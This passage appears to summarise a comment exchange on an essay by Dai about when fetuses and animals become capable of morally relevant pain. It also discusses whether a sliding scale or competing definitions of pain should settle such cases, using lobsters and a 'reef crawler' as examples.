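A reader of Dai's essay asked for an example of a serious present-day problem of this kind. Dai answered by asking when a fetus or baby becomes capable of pain that matters morally, and also asked about animals. The reader saw no crisis in either case, thinking that a fetus comes to matter gradually and that people already manage to eat animals while disapproving of torturing them for fun.

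A sliding scale is a reasonable way to treat fetal pain. The fetal brain develops gradually, so even someone who had settled on one definition of pain should expect borderline cases. Another commenter asked at what month the suffering of 100 fetuses would equal that of one newborn. No one can name the exact month, but we can still know that a fetus's suffering counts for more later in development.

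The reef crawler doesn't fit on such a scale, because it fully meets one definition of pain and fails the other two. Dai replied to the reader that most people don't have to face their ontological crisis yet, though they eventually will. That seems too relaxed about animals, since cooks already have to decide how to kill a lobster, and its status may depend on which definition they use.
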